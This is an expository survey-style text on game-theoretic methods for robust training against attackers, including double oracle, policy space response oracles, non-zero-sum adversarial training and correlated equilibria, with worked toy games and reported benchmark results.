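Double oracle does this, and it dates from 2003. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted to plan a robot's route across a room in which an opponent had hidden sensors. The robot has an astronomical number of possible routes. But if it knows the probability of each sensor placement, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best route, and such a procedure for finding a best response is called an oracle. The method needs one for each player and starts with one arbitrary strategy on each side. It then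 repeats three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies found so far. This gives a mixture for each player.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching the full set of strategies.
3. Add the best responses to the pools. If both are already there, stop.

The process must end because there are finitely many strategies and every round except the last adds at least one. When it ends, no attack in the whole game does better against the defender's mixture than the best attack already in the pool. The same is true of the attacker's mixture with the roles reversed. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

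Each round also gives limits on the value of the game. The best attack against the defender's current mixture sets an upper limit, because the defender can keep the attacker from gaining more than that by playing the mixture. The best defence against the attacker's mixture sets a lower limit in the same way. A developer who stops early therefore knows that further rounds could improve the defence by at most the gap between the two limits.

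In the three-by-three game, attack $i$ works only against defence $i$. We run double oracle on this game from defence 1 and attack 1, assuming that a player adds a strategy only if it does strictly better than those already in its pool. Ties between new strategies go to the lower number.

| Round | Defences in pool | Attacks in pool | Defender's mixture | Loss in restricted game | True worst-case loss |
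|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | defence 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | defence 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | half each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | defence 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | a third each | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In round 1 the developer has only defence 1, which attack 1 beats, so the developer adds defence 2. In round 2, defence 2 stops every attack in the pool, and the attacker adds attack 2. The restricted game is now a guessing game with two options, and each side plays each option half the time. The developer ends the guessing by adding defence 3, which stops both known attacks, and the attacker responds with attack 3. After round 5 neither side can improve.

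In rounds 2 and 4 the defender again scores perfectly against the pool but always loses to an attack outside it. Its worst-case loss also rises from 1/2 in round 3 back to 1 in round 4. A developer who ran out of money after round 4 would therefore do better to deploy the mixture from round 3, even though the round 4 defence scores better against the pool.

The algorithm needed every strategy here because the only equilibrium uses all of them. McMahan and colleagues expected that in realistic problems most strategies would never enter the pool. On seven versions of the robot problem, double oracle finished in 14 to 47 rounds. In one version with 136 sensor placements, it took 10.5 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 2,835 seconds.

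### How bad can it get?

For about twenty years, researchers knew little about the double oracle algorithm's worst case except that it eventually stops. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, then found small games on which it takes exponentially many rounds. Their main example is the bigger-number game, in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 2 points from the other if the numbers differ by exactly one, and 1 point if they differ by more. Equal numbers score 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose $n-1$.

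Suppose both pools contain only 0. The best response is 1, since it wins 2 points and any larger number wins 1. Once both pools contain 0 and 1, the restricted equilibrium is for both to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The players move up one number at a time, even though they could reach the answer in one step, because beating the current opponent narrowly always scores more than beating it by a wide margin. A random start doesn't help much, because both players start in the lower half with probability at least one quarter. In that case at least about $n/2$ rounds remain, since the largest number in the pools rises by at most one per round.

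This bound is exponential because the game has a very short description. If $n=2^k$, the players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, and a machine with about $k$ states can keep the score. It only has to track whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one of them may still end up exactly one ahead, or whether the lead is already larger. With 30 digits, a start in the lower half leads to more than 500 million rounds. The restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round, so no tie-breaking rule would reduce the number of rounds.

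The players in this game do not see each other's digits as they choose. For games in which both sides see everything, Zhang and Sandholm needed a stronger assumption, that ties between best responses are always broken in the way that slows convergence most. Their example drops the bonus for winning by one, so every larger number is an equally good response. Without the assumption, the climb would not be slow, since a player who chose at random among the best responses would roughly halve the remaining distance each time.

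They have a further zero-sum example for games in which no two lines of play lead to the same position. It needs the worst possible start, the worst choice of restricted equilibrium and the worst choice of best response. It also depends on one player adding strategies that gain nothing, so requiring a minimum gain before adding a strategy defeats the construction. (They give a general-sum example too.)

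In practice, double oracle and its relatives usually converge quickly. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in games far too large to enumerate. A common explanation, that many games have an equilibrium that uses few strategies, is incomplete, because double oracle converges slowly on the bigger-number game even though its equilibrium uses only one strategy per player. The speed must also depend on whether best responses to weak opponents lead towards strong strategies, and no theorem so far lets a developer predict whether they will.

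Some variants of double oracle have better guarantees for sequential games. Extensive-form double oracle stores individual actions at each decision point rather than complete plans. Adding one action makes many new plans available, and the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the game tree. This helps if the tree is a manageable size, but each round needs more simulation than a round of ordinary double oracle.

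The proof of termination also fails if there are infinitely many strategies, because the pool might grow forever. An attacker who can change a pixel by any amount up to $\varepsilon$ has infinitely many. Approximate convergence is still possible in some such games. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies double oracle to a game in which rangers divide their patrol hours over a park and an opponent chooses a distribution of poachers' behaviour within a set distance of a learned forecast. The method reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability after finitely many rounds and samples, partly because the opponent's best response has an exact formula.

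### When best responses come from training

Policy space response oracles (PSRO) adapts double oracle to players that are neural networks. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three changes. A meta-solver, which need not compute a Nash equilibrium, chooses the mixture that each player trains against. Any search or learning method can supply the responses, which may be only approximate. The entries in the payoff table are estimated from simulated games.

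In the original version by Lanctot and colleagues, each player starts with one random policy. To add a policy, the algorithm trains a network over many games, each against an opponent drawn from the current mixture. It then plays the new policy against the stored opponents to fill in the table. With $K$ attackers and $K$ defenders already stored, adding one of each requires estimating $2K+1$ new entries.

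The freedom to choose a meta-solver matters because an equilibrium of the restricted game may give most of the pool no weight. In the bigger-number game, it gives all the weight to the largest number found so far. The developer then keeps the old attackers in storage but never trains against them, and the new defender may lose to them. Lanctot and colleagues responded with a solver called projected replicator dynamics. It raises the probability of strategies that do better than the current average and lowers the probability of the rest, but keeps each of the $K+1$ strategies at a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration.

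Equal weights, as in fictitious play, avoid the same problem but have a different drawback. Fictitious play can give an important attacker more weight only by finding it again, which could require another training run to produce an attacker the developer already has. A solver that uses the payoff table can change the weight directly.

Approximate best responses weaken the guarantee more than approximate payoffs or an unusual solver do. In a finite game, PSRO with a Nash solver still converges eventually if training has some chance of finding a profitable response whenever one exists. In a large game, a developer can't verify that condition or wait for eventual convergence. When training stops finding improvements, the developer has a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a term that Bighashdel and colleagues take from earlier work by Oliehoek and others. It means only that training found no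 better response with the computation available.

For example, suppose that in round 4 of the toy run, the attacker's training fails to find attack 3. Neither side then has anything to add, so the algorithm stops with defence 3 and a measured worst-case loss of 0, although the true loss is 1. Leaving aside noise in the estimates, measured exploitability is a lower bound on true exploitability, because the true value depends on the best response among all strategies, and a trained opponent does at most as well as that.

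The guarantee no longer holds if even one oracle is weak. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses double oracle in a contest between an attacker and an opponent who chooses visibility profiles. Because the search for profiles is approximate, the algorithm ends in what the paper calls an approximate empirical equilibrium. The paper also describes a common stopping rule, halting once the value of the restricted game barely changes between rounds. That rule would fail badly in the bigger-number game. If both players start from 0, the restricted game has value 0 in every round, so the algorithm would halt almost immediately at a strategy that the next number up beats by the maximum score.

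### Choosing what to train against and what to keep

The developer's weakness in round 4 of the toy run came from its choice of mixture. It already had all three defences, and an equal mixture of them would have held every attack to one third. But the solution to the restricted game used defence 3 alone, because attack 3 wasn't in the attack pool.

Anytime PSRO addresses this by looking for the mixture of stored strategies that does best against any opponent, stored or not. An opponent from outside the pool trains against the mixture while the algorithm adjusts it, which adds computation to each round. With exact calculations, the result can't get worse as the pool grows, because the old mixtures remain available. In the toy run, the lowest worst-case loss available from the defence pool is 1, then 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. Ordinary PSRO doesn't guarantee this, and Bighashdel and colleagues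 cite an example in which exploitability rises until the last round. They also repeat a warning from Wang and others that the exploitability of the best available mixture never rises for any method that only adds strategies, so a falling curve doesn't show that a method adds good ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any meta-solver that uses only the payoffs between stored strategies and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies on which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy, even with exact best responses. These games need not be hard. On some games with 100 strategies, a solver of this kind needs 99 rounds while another solver needs three, but the faster one must already know payoffs from the full game.

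Their algorithm, Global PSRO, tries to get some of that information by experiment. In each round it forms several mixtures of the stored strategies, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random, and trains a response to each. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that response joined the pool. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the strongest opponent found during the estimation. To reduce computation, a single network produces all the responses, taking the mixture as an extra input.

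The main test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. These are estimates of the lowest exploitability available from each method's pool, after equal amounts of training (lower is better):

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 38.4 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with a Nash solver | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
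| NeuPL with the AlphaRank solver | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.046 |

NeuPL, which also stores its strategies in one shared network, was ahead at first and had the best final result among the older methods. Anytime PSRO had a large early lead over ordinary PSRO but lost it by the end. Global PSRO finished with about a third of NeuPL's exploitability. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, much of the benefit disappeared, so the gain seems to come from the selection step. Calculating exploitability exactly would have taken too much computation in this game, so the numbers are estimates from extensively trained opponents, and the true values may be higher for every method. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO with a Nash solver did slightly better than Global PSRO. The restricted game soon covers most of a game that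 small, so a global search has little left to find.

Other variants reward new strategies for differing from those already in the pool.

### Making each round cheaper

Theory gives no small upper bound on the number of rounds, so the work each round requires matters. In ordinary PSRO, each player trains separately, and the games generated to train one player don't help train the other. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead proposes having the current mixtures play each other once, recording the games, and training every player's response on those recordings.

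The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in the larger Leduc poker. The recordings cover only play in which both sides follow their current strategies, but a best response may depend on moves that neither side makes. The most successful remedy was targeted exploration. While recording, each player acts with probability $\delta$ as the response it is currently training would, and otherwise follows its mixture. In Leduc poker, this came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half the training games. Returning to separate training in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap. Sharing can save at most half the training games when there is one attacker and one defender, so the method has more to offer in games with many players.

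In the exploring version, if each player finds a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best one to the perturbed mixtures, the final strategies are guaranteed to form an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon+2R\delta$, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs. The best results in Leduc poker came at $\delta=0.5$, where the bound is $\varepsilon+R$. No player can ever gain more than $R$ by changing strategy, so the guarantee is trivial at that setting. The evidence for the method comes from experiments with three random seeds per setting.

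*Virtual Double Oracle* saves computation at a different point, when the algorithm recalculates the mixtures. An earlier method, online double oracle, runs multiplicative weights on the pool and occasionally adds a new best response. Each time, it resets all the weights to be equal and discards what it had learned about the old strategies. Wang and colleagues keep that information and give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the pool from the start. This takes only one calculation because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, which makes a strategy's total loss over $\tau$ past rounds equal to $\tau$ times its loss against the opponent's average mixture. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each of them 1/3.

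With a final pool of $k$ strategies and $T$ rounds of learning, exploitability within the pool shrinks like $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ for online double oracle. The faster rate requires that new strategies not repeatedly receive almost all the weight when they are added. Exploitability in the full game also includes any extra gain available from strategies outside the pool, which the theorem does not bound.

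In Kuhn poker the new method found a pool with almost no exploitability after about 20 best responses, while online double oracle needed about 55. The advantage depended on the quality of the responses. When Wang and colleagues made the oracle choose a random action at 10% of its decision points, the method did worse than online double oracle in Leduc poker and in a four-card version of Goofspiel. They think the method puts too much weight on early, noisy responses. A version that weakens the influence of the past by a factor of 50 reached the lowest exploitability in both games, although they picked that factor after seeing the results.

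## What guarantees remain when attacker and defender are not exact opposites?

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, even when the players' payoffs don't cancel, but an equilibrium strategy then no longer guarantees the defender protection against other attacks. In a zero-sum game, any attack that would hurt the defender more than the equilibrium attack would also benefit the attacker more, so the equilibrium already accounts for it. In a general-sum game, the attacker may leave a devastating attack unused because it gains nothing from it, but another attacker with different aims might use it. The guarantees that remain are those a developer can state using only the defender's payoffs.

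### A loss that stands in for errors

The min-max formula describes a zero-sum game, since the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. But the developer wants to reduce the number of wrong answers, and gradient methods can't work with that number directly because a tiny change to the input or the weights usually doesn't change it. Both sides therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitute suits the defender but misleads the attacker.

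The defender can use cross-entropy as an upper limit on the error rate. With logarithms to base 2, every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 1, so a model with an average cross-entropy of 0.1 is wrong on at most a tenth of the inputs. An attacker who raises the cross-entropy is not guaranteed to raise the error rate, which may stay at zero.

Their example compares two possible outputs, to which we assign probabilities here for ten classes. One change to an image leaves the model almost undecided, with probability 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for a second class and 0.10 for each of the others. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and the second class 0.51. Only the second change makes the model wrong, but the cross-entropy (now with natural logarithms) is 2.21 for the first change and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the harmless change. As the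 number of classes grows, the loss of the undecided but correct output increases without limit, while the loss of the wrong output stays near 0.7.

The problem arises only with three or more classes. With two, the model is wrong exactly when it gives the correct class a probability below one half, so if any change causes an error, the one with the highest cross-entropy does. With ten classes, the model can be either right or wrong when the cross-entropy is between 0.69 and 2.30.

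Robey and colleagues also give an example of a small linear classifier with this flaw. It assigns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for classes 1, 2 and 3, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to class 1 and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it a distance of up to 0.8. To maximise the cross-entropy, the attacker moves it straight up to $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The cross-entropy is then 0.97, but the classifier still predicts class 1. A diagonal move to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives a lower cross-entropy of 0.92, but the scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly predicts class 3. The upward move gives the higher cross-entropy because it reduces the correct class's lead over both other classes, but an error requires only one of them to overtake it.

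Their remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. Write $f_\theta(x)_j$ for the model's score for class $j$. The new problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The quantity in the last bracket is the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the change that maximises this margin, then keeps the change with the largest margin overall. If that margin is positive, the attacker has found an error; otherwise, no allowed change causes one. The defender trains on the result with ordinary cross-entropy. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint in another.

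The game is formally general-sum because the attacker maximises a margin while the defender minimises a cross-entropy. The new attacker is still closer to the defender's true opponent than the old one was, because it finds an error whenever one exists. However, the proof assumes that the attacker solves its problem exactly, which gradient search on a deep network does not guarantee.

Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA and tested training against it on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network. They evaluated each method at two checkpoints, the one that did best on held-out data and the last one. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training, and the number after each name is the number of attack steps.

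| Training method | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.4% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 | 77.2% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The older methods all show robust overfitting late in training. Their accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. BETA shows almost no such decline. At their best checkpoints, however, the methods differ by only two points, so a developer who stops standard training at the right moment loses little accuracy.

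BETA also requires much more computation, because with ten classes it runs nine separate searches per image. With only five steps per search, accuracy at the best checkpoint was 41.4%, below that of standard training. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatched loss, but their experiment changed both the objective and the number of searches, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

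When used to test trained models, BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and took about a fifth of the time. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time came at least as close to AutoAttack on all nine.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

In image classification the underlying contest is still zero-sum, and the payoffs are not exact opposites only because errors are hard to optimise. In other applications the two sides want different things. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) uses email as its main case. A fraudster wants profit from stolen account details. The email provider wants to catch spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail, and losing a business message may harm it far more than letting spam through.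 Rewriting messages also reduces the sender's profit, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

A defender nearly always has some aim besides resisting attacks, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. AdvGame trains an attacking and a defending language model together, using rewards that don't sum to zero.

Some of these differences are harmless. Suppose attack $j$ against defence $i$ gives the attacker a gain of $a_{ij}$ at the defender's expense. The defender also earns $u_i$ for being useful on ordinary inputs, and the attacker pays $c_j$ to mount the attack. The payoffs are

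$$\text{defender: } -a_{ij}+u_i,\qquad \text{attacker: } a_{ij}-c_j .$$

Suppose the defender receives $-a_{ij}+u_i$ and the attacker receives $a_{ij}-c_j$ when defence $i$ meets attack $j$. These payoffs don't generally sum to zero, but adding $c_j$ to the defender's payoff and subtracting $u_i$ from the attacker's makes them exact opposites. Neither change affects best responses, because $c_j$ is the same for every defence and $u_i$ is the same for every attack. The adjusted zero-sum game therefore has the same equilibria as the original, and any method for finding equilibria of zero-sum games still works. The penalty for moving inputs in the game of Pinot and colleagues is a term like $c_j$.

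The guarantee weakens slightly even here. An equilibrium strategy secures the value $V$ of the adjusted game, so the defender's real payoff against attack $j$ is at least $V-c_j$, where $c_j$ is the attack's cost to the attacker. An attacker that ignores these costs can choose an attack with a large $c_j$ and push the defender below its equilibrium payoff.

The adjustment fails when the difference depends on the attack and the defence together. For example, a provider may lose a lot of money when a particular scam gets past a lax filter, while the sender earns less from it than from ordinary junk mail. No bonus that depends only on the defence, or cost that depends only on the attack, can reproduce that difference.

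### Lenient or strict

The smallest game with this problem has two defences and two attacks. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

| | Mild attack | Severe attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient defence** | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **Strict defence** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The lenient defence and the mild attack form an equilibrium. The defender's payoff would drop from 3 to 1 if it switched to the strict defence, and the attacker's would drop from 1 to 0 if it switched to the severe attack. But the lenient defence is safe only if the attacker's preferences match the payoffs in the table. If an attacker chooses the severe attack anyway, out of malice or by mistake, the defender loses 10. The strict defence guarantees the defender a payoff of 1 against any attacker.

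In a zero-sum game, no attack against the equilibrium defence can leave the defender with less than its equilibrium payoff. Let $v$ be that payoff, so the attacker's is $-v$. The attacker can't gain by switching to another attack, so no attack gives it more than $-v$ or leaves the defender with less than $v$. If the attacker in the table received the negative of the defender's payoffs, it would get 10 from the severe attack against the lenient defence and −3 from the mild one. It would switch to the severe attack, so lenient against mild would not be an equilibrium.

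The game also has no single value, because the defender gets 3 at the first equilibrium and 1 at a second, where a strict defender faces the severe attack. Neither side gains by deviating from this second equilibrium, since the defender would lose 11 by becoming lenient and the attacker gets 0 against a strict defender whatever it does. The attacker can even mix in the mild attack with probability up to 11/13 before the defender would do better by being lenient.

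Nor can the players combine strategies from different equilibria. If the defender plays its part of the first equilibrium and the attacker plays its part of the second, lenient meets severe and the payoff is −10. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are two equilibria with defender payoffs $v$ and $v'$. When $p$ meets $q'$, the defender gets at least $v$, because $q$ is the most damaging reply to $p$, and at most $v'$, because $p'$ is the best reply to $q'$. So $v\le v'$, and the same argument with the equilibria swapped gives $v'\le v$. The payoffs are therefore equal, and the defender doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

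MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure the danger by a strategy's *vulnerability*, which is how much its payoff drops when it faces the worst opponents it might meet instead of the expected ones. The vulnerability is 13 for the lenient defence at the first equilibrium and zero for the strict defence.

They also show that with more than one attacker, payoffs that sum to zero don't guarantee that an equilibrium protects the defender when attackers change strategy together. In their example, a defender can relax or defend, and each of two other players can attack either the defender or the other attacker. A relaxed defender loses $\beta$ to each player who attacks it. If only one attacker targets the defender, he gains $\beta$ from the defender but loses $\beta$ to the other attacker. It is therefore an equilibrium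 for the defender to relax while the other two attack each other. But if both switch to attacking the defender, each gains $\beta$ and the defender loses $2\beta$. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this because it only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone.

The defender would be safer if the equilibrium also held separately in each two-player contest. If no attacker could gain more than $\gamma$ in its own zero-sum contest with the defender, the defender's total loss would be at most $\gamma$ per attacker. MacQueen and Wright call this property subgame stability, and prove that self-play yields strategies with limited vulnerability in games that are close enough to subgame stable.

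### Making sure there is only one equilibrium

If the trouble comes from having several equilibria, one response is to look for games that have only one. Brückner and colleagues found conditions under which this is true of the spam game when both sides choose at the same time. Each player's cost is a sum of losses over the messages plus a penalty. The filter's penalty is on large weights, and the sender's is on changing the messages. The main conditions are:

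- The losses are smooth and convex, and the penalties are strongly convex.
- The two players' loss functions have the same curvature at every point. The logistic loss and its mirror image satisfy this.
- The product of the two penalty strengths exceeds a threshold, which depends on the losses and on how much each player cares about each message.

The third condition has a practical reading. A sender with a weak penalty can change its messages a great deal, so the filter needs a strong penalty on its weights to compensate. Under these conditions, gradient-based methods provably find the equilibrium. (An earlier theorem by two of the three had claimed uniqueness under other conditions, until Kanzow found a flaw in the proof.)

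When the equilibrium is unique, the developer knows which one the attacker has in mind, but this doesn't help if the developer has misjudged the attacker's costs. Brückner and colleagues assume, among other things, that the players are rational and have full knowledge of both cost functions. The convexity requirement also rules out deep networks.

An attacker can often study a filter before writing messages to get past it. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) therefore models the defender as moving first. The attacker sees the classifier and then generates messages that minimise its own loss. If several choices are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will pick the one that is worst for the defender.

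They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in two collections and tested on later years. One collection held 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and the other about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. On email, their classifier was usually worse than ordinary logistic regression, and never better, up to 2001, but it did better in later years, as spammers adapted. The reviews showed a similar pattern. The best results came when the simulated attacker added only 5% or 7.5% to the malicious part of the training data. Results also depended heavily on the starting point of the optimisation, so a developer without data from future years might not find the good settings.

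Assuming the worst about ties gives the defender little protection against small errors about the attacker's preferences. In the lenient–strict game, if the severe attack were worth exactly 1 to the attacker against the lenient defence, the attacker would be indifferent, and a pessimistic defender would expect the severe attack and choose to be strict. But if the defender believes the attack is worth 0.99 when it is actually worth 1.01, it chooses to be lenient and loses 10.

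### What goes wrong in training

Double oracle still stops at an equilibrium in a finite general-sum game if it can solve the restricted game in each round, but the equilibrium may be a bad one. In the lenient–strict game, if the algorithm starts with the lenient defence and the mild attack, neither player has a better response, so it stops immediately with an exploitability of zero. The severe attack never enters the pool, however long the attacker trains, because it gives the attacker a lower payoff against the lenient defence. If the algorithm starts with the strict defence and the severe attack, it stops there instead.

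Lanctot and colleagues warn of this for PSRO, noting that responses to an equilibrium in a general-sum game overfit to that equilibrium. They measured a related kind of overfitting in laser tag, where two players move around a small map and score a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They trained several pairs of players separately, changing only the random seed, and then matched players from different pairs. The average total score fell by 34% on the most open map and by 72% on the largest. For players trained in a parallel version of PSRO, against mixtures of earlier opponents, it fell by only 5.5% and 15% on the same maps. In two other games, where players had no need to coordinate, switching partners made almost no difference.

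Solving the restricted game also becomes harder. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of strategies. For general-sum games the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a large class of problems that always have solutions but no known fast general method for finding them. Even approximate equilibria are intractable in some kinds of two-player game, as Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) note in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. These are worst-case results, and a restricted game with a few dozen strategies may well be manageable. Even when the computation is easy, the problem of choosing among several equilibria remains.

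That choice can make training extremely slow. In the *incrementing game* of Zhang and Sandholm, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. If one player's number is exactly one higher than the other's, that player gains $\alpha$ and the other loses a larger amount $\beta$. If the numbers are equal, both players get 0, and in all other cases both players lose. When the pools contain the numbers from 0 to $t$, both players choosing $t$ is an equilibrium, and the best response to it is $t+1$. Double oracle can therefore start from 0 and add one number at a time until it reaches $n-1$.

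Zhang and Sandholm build this game with $n=2^k$ numbers from a game tree whose size is polynomial in $k$, so the number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game. Their result assumes that the algorithm always picks the equilibrium that prolongs the process. In this game, that equilibrium also has the highest total payoff, so a designer might easily pick it on purpose. Requiring a minimum gain before adding a strategy prevents the slowdown in their zero-sum game tree, but it doesn't help here because every step brings a real gain. Since equal numbers always pay 0, both players have the same payoff after each of the exponentially many rounds, and a developer who watched only the scores would see no progress.

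### Ranking strategies instead of solving for equilibrium

Muller and colleagues avoid choosing among equilibria by using $\alpha$-Rank, a solution concept that always gives a single answer. It starts from a graph with one node for each combination of strategies. An arrow leads from one combination to another if exactly one player has changed strategy and that player gains. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small probability of going backwards, and $\alpha$-Rank is the long-run share of time the walk spends at each node. The walk spends most of its time in groups of nodes that the arrows lead into but not out of. Computing these shares only requires solving a system of linear equations.

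$\alpha$-Rank can make PSRO stop too early when used with ordinary best responses. Muller and colleagues give a symmetric zero-sum game with strategies A, B, C, D and X. The first four beat one another by wide margins, and X beats all of them narrowly. Starting from C, the algorithm adds D, then A, then B. C is then the best response to the mixture because it beats B by so much. Since C is already in the set, the algorithm stops without finding X.

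They therefore replace the best response with the strategy that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of the margins. A beats a third of the same mixture by weight, B half, C a third, D a sixth and X all of it, so the algorithm adds X.

With this rule, PSRO provably reaches part of the right group of strategies in symmetric two-player games, where both sides draw on the same pool. The guarantee is weaker for an attacker and a defender, who have different strategies. The search can get trapped in a cycle unless the algorithm is required to add strategies that aren't yet in the pool. With that requirement, it eventually finds at least one complete group. In tests on random games with up to five players, the rule found the relevant strategies more often than best responses did.

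$\alpha$-Rank ignores the size of a loss, which is its weakness for a defender. No arrow leads out of lenient against mild, so the walk can settle there. Changing the −10 in the table to −10,000 would not change any of the arrows.

### A coordinator the attacker won't obey

Letting the players coordinate also avoids the computational problem. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a trusted coordinator draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player its own strategy. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear their instructions, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

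*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the benefit with two drivers at a junction. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they still crash once in 121 attempts on average. A traffic light that picks one driver at random avoids both problems, and neither driver gains by ignoring it.

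Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, because the conditions that define them are linear in the probabilities. A game usually has many, so Marris and colleagues pick the one with the most evenly spread probabilities, meaning the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This equilibrium always exists and is unique.

Joint PSRO, an algorithm from Marris and colleagues, uses a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium as its meta-solver. In the coarse version, each player trains one response to the other players' part of the joint distribution. In the full version, a player trains a separate response for each instruction it might receive, against what the others would do when it receives that instruction. Marris and colleagues prove that the coarse version converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium and the full version to a correlated equilibrium, with any number of players and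 any payoffs. The proof is essentially the one for double oracle, and it too requires exact best responses. In the worst case, convergence takes exponentially long.

One game used to test Joint PSRO resembles a contest between attacker and defender. A smuggler tries to bring in contraband, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo or take a bribe. Joint PSRO found the outcome with the highest total payoff for the two players, a measure that counts the smuggler's profits as much as the sheriff's. In the lenient–strict game, the outcome with the highest total payoff is lenient against mild.

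No coordinator tells a real attacker what to play. During training, the shared history of play can coordinate the learners instead, because each reacts to what the other has just done. This coordination ends once the developer deploys the defender. MacQueen and Wright point out that the defender must then use its *marginal* strategy, playing each defence as often as the joint distribution did but independently of what the attacker is doing. Even if all players use their marginal strategies from the same correlated equilibrium, the result may not be an equilibrium.

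The lenient–strict game shows how much the defender can lose. Let a coordinator toss a coin and call for lenient and mild on heads, strict and severe on tails. This is a correlated equilibrium. A player told its own part knows the other's, and neither can gain by disobeying. The defender's average payoff is $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot1=2$. Without the coordinator, each player tosses its own coin, all four cells are equally likely, and the defender's average is

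$$\tfrac14(3-10+1+1)=-1.25 .$$

Against an attacker who always uses the severe attack, the average is −4.5. The strict defence would have guaranteed 1.

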